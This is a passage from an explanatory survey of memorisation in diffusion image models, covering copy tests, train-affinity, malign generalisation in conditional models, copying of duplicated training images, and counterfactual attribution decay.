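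Fitting the empirical score at noise levels above σ₀ is safe only if the empirical score is close to the population score at those levels. For an m-dimensional Gaussian cluster, with σ₀ equal to half the cluster's standard deviation, N must exceed 5^(m/2) by the collapse formula from earlier, which is about 30 billion examples when m = 30.

### Samples that lean towards the training set

A model can depend heavily on individual training images and still pass a copy test. Suppose the true distribution is a Gaussian with mean zero and equal spread in all directions. A model picks a training image y, draws a fresh image z from the true distribution, and outputs

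x = 0.8y + 0.6z

In high dimensions, x is about 0.45 times as far from y as from any other training image, so it does not count as a copy under the 1/3 rule. FID would be close to perfect, because each y is itself a draw from the true distribution and so x has the right distribution on average over training sets. Yet every sample has a correlation of 0.8 with one training image. For images of CIFAR-10's size, a sample independent of 50,000 training images would rarely have a correlation above 0.1 with any of them.

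Kaiser and Kollmann use the term *structural memorisation* for a systematic difference in how a model treats training data and unseen data, whether or not any sample is a copy. The gap in denoising error described earlier is one sign of it. They measure this gap relative to the training error:

G(σ) = (validation error − training error) / training error

With enough training, the validation error at intermediate noise began to rise while the training error kept falling, as in ordinary overfitting.

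That comparison requires the clean image behind each noisy one, which does not exist for a point on a sampling path. Kaiser and Kollmann therefore compared the DINOv2 features of the denoiser's estimate at such a point with those of real images from the same class. They averaged the cosine similarity to the 20 nearest training images and subtracted the same average for validation images. This difference, the *train-affinity*, increased with training time and model size. The similarity to validation images did not decrease, so the samples were not getting worse in general. They were becoming more similar to real images, and the increase was larger for training images.

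The increase in train-affinity during training is more informative than its value at any one time. Nearest neighbours are closer in a larger reference set whatever the model does, so the value depends partly on the set's size, which stays fixed during training. A positive train-affinity also does not measure how far the generated distribution is from the true one. In the Gaussian example, comparing samples with held-out images would reveal the problem immediately, but counting copies would miss it however many samples one generated.

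### One answer for every condition

Models that generate from a caption or another condition can fail in a different way. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies training sets in which each condition is unique and paired with one image. At test time, the model receives new conditions. In super-resolution, for example, the condition is a thumbnail and the model generates a sharp image that fits it. Many sharp images fit the same thumbnail, so a good model should generate a variety of them.

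Kim and Lee define *malign generalisation* as two trends that occur together in networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data. As the network gets wider, it more accurately predicts the average of the images that fit a new condition, but the variety of its outputs for that condition shrinks below the true variety.

Both trends come from the training problem. For a training condition, the target is the same clean image however much noise is added, so the network can lower its loss by ignoring the noisy image and relying on the condition. Kim and Lee analyse a random-feature network on Gaussian data, where the linear part of the network responds to the noisy image in the same way under every condition, so a network that learns to ignore the noisy image at training conditions also ignores it at new ones. In the limit of infinite width, the network predicts the average as well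 as ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, but the variety vanishes because every starting noise leads to the same image for a given condition.

Restored images are commonly judged by their squared distance from the original, which would favour a model that always returns the average of the images that fit a condition. Let V be the true variance of those images. The average has an expected squared distance of V from the original. A perfect model draws one of the images at random, so its output and the original are independent draws, and the expected squared distance between them is 2V. Detecting the lack of variety requires generating several images for the same condition and comparing them.

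Kim and Lee tested U-Nets of four widths on 32,768 greyscale faces of 32×32 pixels. The networks generated faces from a condition, which was either a noisy version of the face or a thumbnail of 8×8, 4×4 or 2×2 pixels. As width increased, the faces generated for new conditions became less varied, and the error of their average rose slightly around the width at which memorisation began, then fell. With the 8×8 thumbnails, one network copied its training images when given training thumbnails. It produced new faces when given test thumbnails, but the four faces it generated for one thumbnail were nearly identical.

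Copy tests at new conditions almost completely missed this. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of samples were copies in every setting except the widest network with 2×2 thumbnails, where the rate was 1.9 per cent. A four-pixel thumbnail can easily resemble one from the training set.

More informative conditions also caused narrower networks to memorise. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' experiment, in which giving every CIFAR-10 image its own label made a network copy most of the images. Kim and Lee's U-Nets receive the condition as an extra image channel, whereas large text-to-image models usually feed the caption into attention layers. Kim and Lee leave open how this difference affects the result.

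### How a model that generalises can copy a duplicated image

In 2023, researchers showed that Stable Diffusion, which normally generates new images, could also reproduce images from its training set. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in total. By a strict distance test, the model reproduced 94 training images almost exactly, and inspection by eye raised the number to 109. Most of these images appeared at least 100 times in the training set.

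That is about one in 3,700 of the images they tried. The search covered only heavily duplicated images, so the figure does not apply to images that occur once, or to models trained on data without the duplicates. Kim and Lee also mention that large training sets contain repeated and templated captions, which their theory leaves out.

A model can generalise on most of its data but memorise a few images because, by the kernel argument, memorisation starts earlier for images that occur more often. With Bonnaire and colleagues' largest training set, the model was expected to start copying ordinary faces after 9.8 million steps. It should start copying an image with 100 duplicates after about 98,000 steps, roughly when its samples first become good. If training stopped then, the model would generalise except on that image.

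This estimate is rough because it assumes that the duplicates do not change how the network learns everything else. Captions can make the problem worse. If all 100 duplicates share a caption that no other image has, the caption alone identifies the image, and the network trains on that image-caption pair 100 times as often as on an ordinary one.

If copies of one image make up 100 of a billion training examples, reproducing that image perfectly has almost no effect on the test loss or on FID, because both average over many images.

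Whether the copy is an error depends on why the duplicates exist. A famous poster may occur often because many websites show it. The true distribution of web images then gives that exact poster a positive probability, and a model that matched this distribution perfectly would sometimes generate it. But if a program simply downloaded the same page repeatedly, the duplicates are an accident of data collection. Removing duplicates helps the model generate novel images in both cases, but for the poster it also moves the training data away from the true distribution.

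### What changes when one image or artist is missing?

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied the influence of training data by asking how much a generated image would change if part of that data had been missing, rather than by relying on resemblance. Testing this directly would require training a new model for every omission, so they built models from which they could remove data after training.

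Each model is an ensemble of component networks trained on different subsets of the data. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an ensemble whose sampler combines the components' outputs at every denoising step. To remove an image's influence, Dai and Gifford switch off every component that trained on it and generate again from the same starting noise, so the new output does not depend on that image. They repeat this for every unit of training data, which can be a single image, all images of one person or all works by one artist. The sample's *counterfactual radius* is the largest change that any removal causes.

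They trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven datasets. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. The fit explained 85 per cent of the variation when they measured change in pixels and 59 per cent when they used features from OpenCLIP, a network that compares the content of images. They call this fall *attribution decay* and found it for images, people and artists. It also occurred in models that generate from captions or class labels.

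One image is a smaller share of a larger dataset, which could explain why the radius falls. To keep the share constant, Dai and Gifford divided the MNIST collection of handwritten digits into 96 parts and removed one part at a time. The radius still fell as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images. It also fell as the amount of face data grew, with every network trained for the same number of epochs.

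*What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) points out that removing components leaves a smaller ensemble than retraining without the data would. To check their method, Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 ordinary models on MNIST subsets of 256 and 1,024 images, leaving one image out for almost all of the models. The radius was again smaller for the larger set, which confirms the direction of the effect, but only for small sets of simple images. Combining components might also weaken the pull towards any one image, since only some of them were trained on it.

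In a version of MNIST with only black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 samples had a radius of exactly zero. No single training image affected any pixel in these samples.

A small radius is evidence against copying only for images that occur once. If a sample were a copy of such an image, removing the image would normally change the sample greatly. But suppose every image occurs twice in the training set and the model is the exact minimiser. All its samples are copies, but removing one of the two originals leaves the other, so the same starting noise would almost always lead to the same picture. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, reports a related remark by Dai that a model could still generate something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* without having trained on the painting, if parodies or glimpses of it remained in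 the data.

A sample's resemblance to a training image is not reliable evidence that the image influenced it. Dai and Gifford attributed each sample to the most similar training image, removed that image's unit and generated the sample again. If the new sample was still most similar to the removed image, they counted the attribution as false. After adjusting for chance, they found that false attributions became more common as the training sets grew. But for one image from a model trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest match was a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's work changed the result significantly.

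The radius also measures the influence of only one unit at a time. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) describes a CIFAR-10 experiment that retrained a model without the group of training images that most influenced a sample. The retrained model turned the same starting noise into a noticeably different image. A sample can therefore depend on a group of images even if it does not depend on any one of them.

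A model that always returned the same blurred face would have a radius close to zero, so a small radius does not imply that a model generates the true distribution. Agreement between networks trained on separate data does not imply this either.
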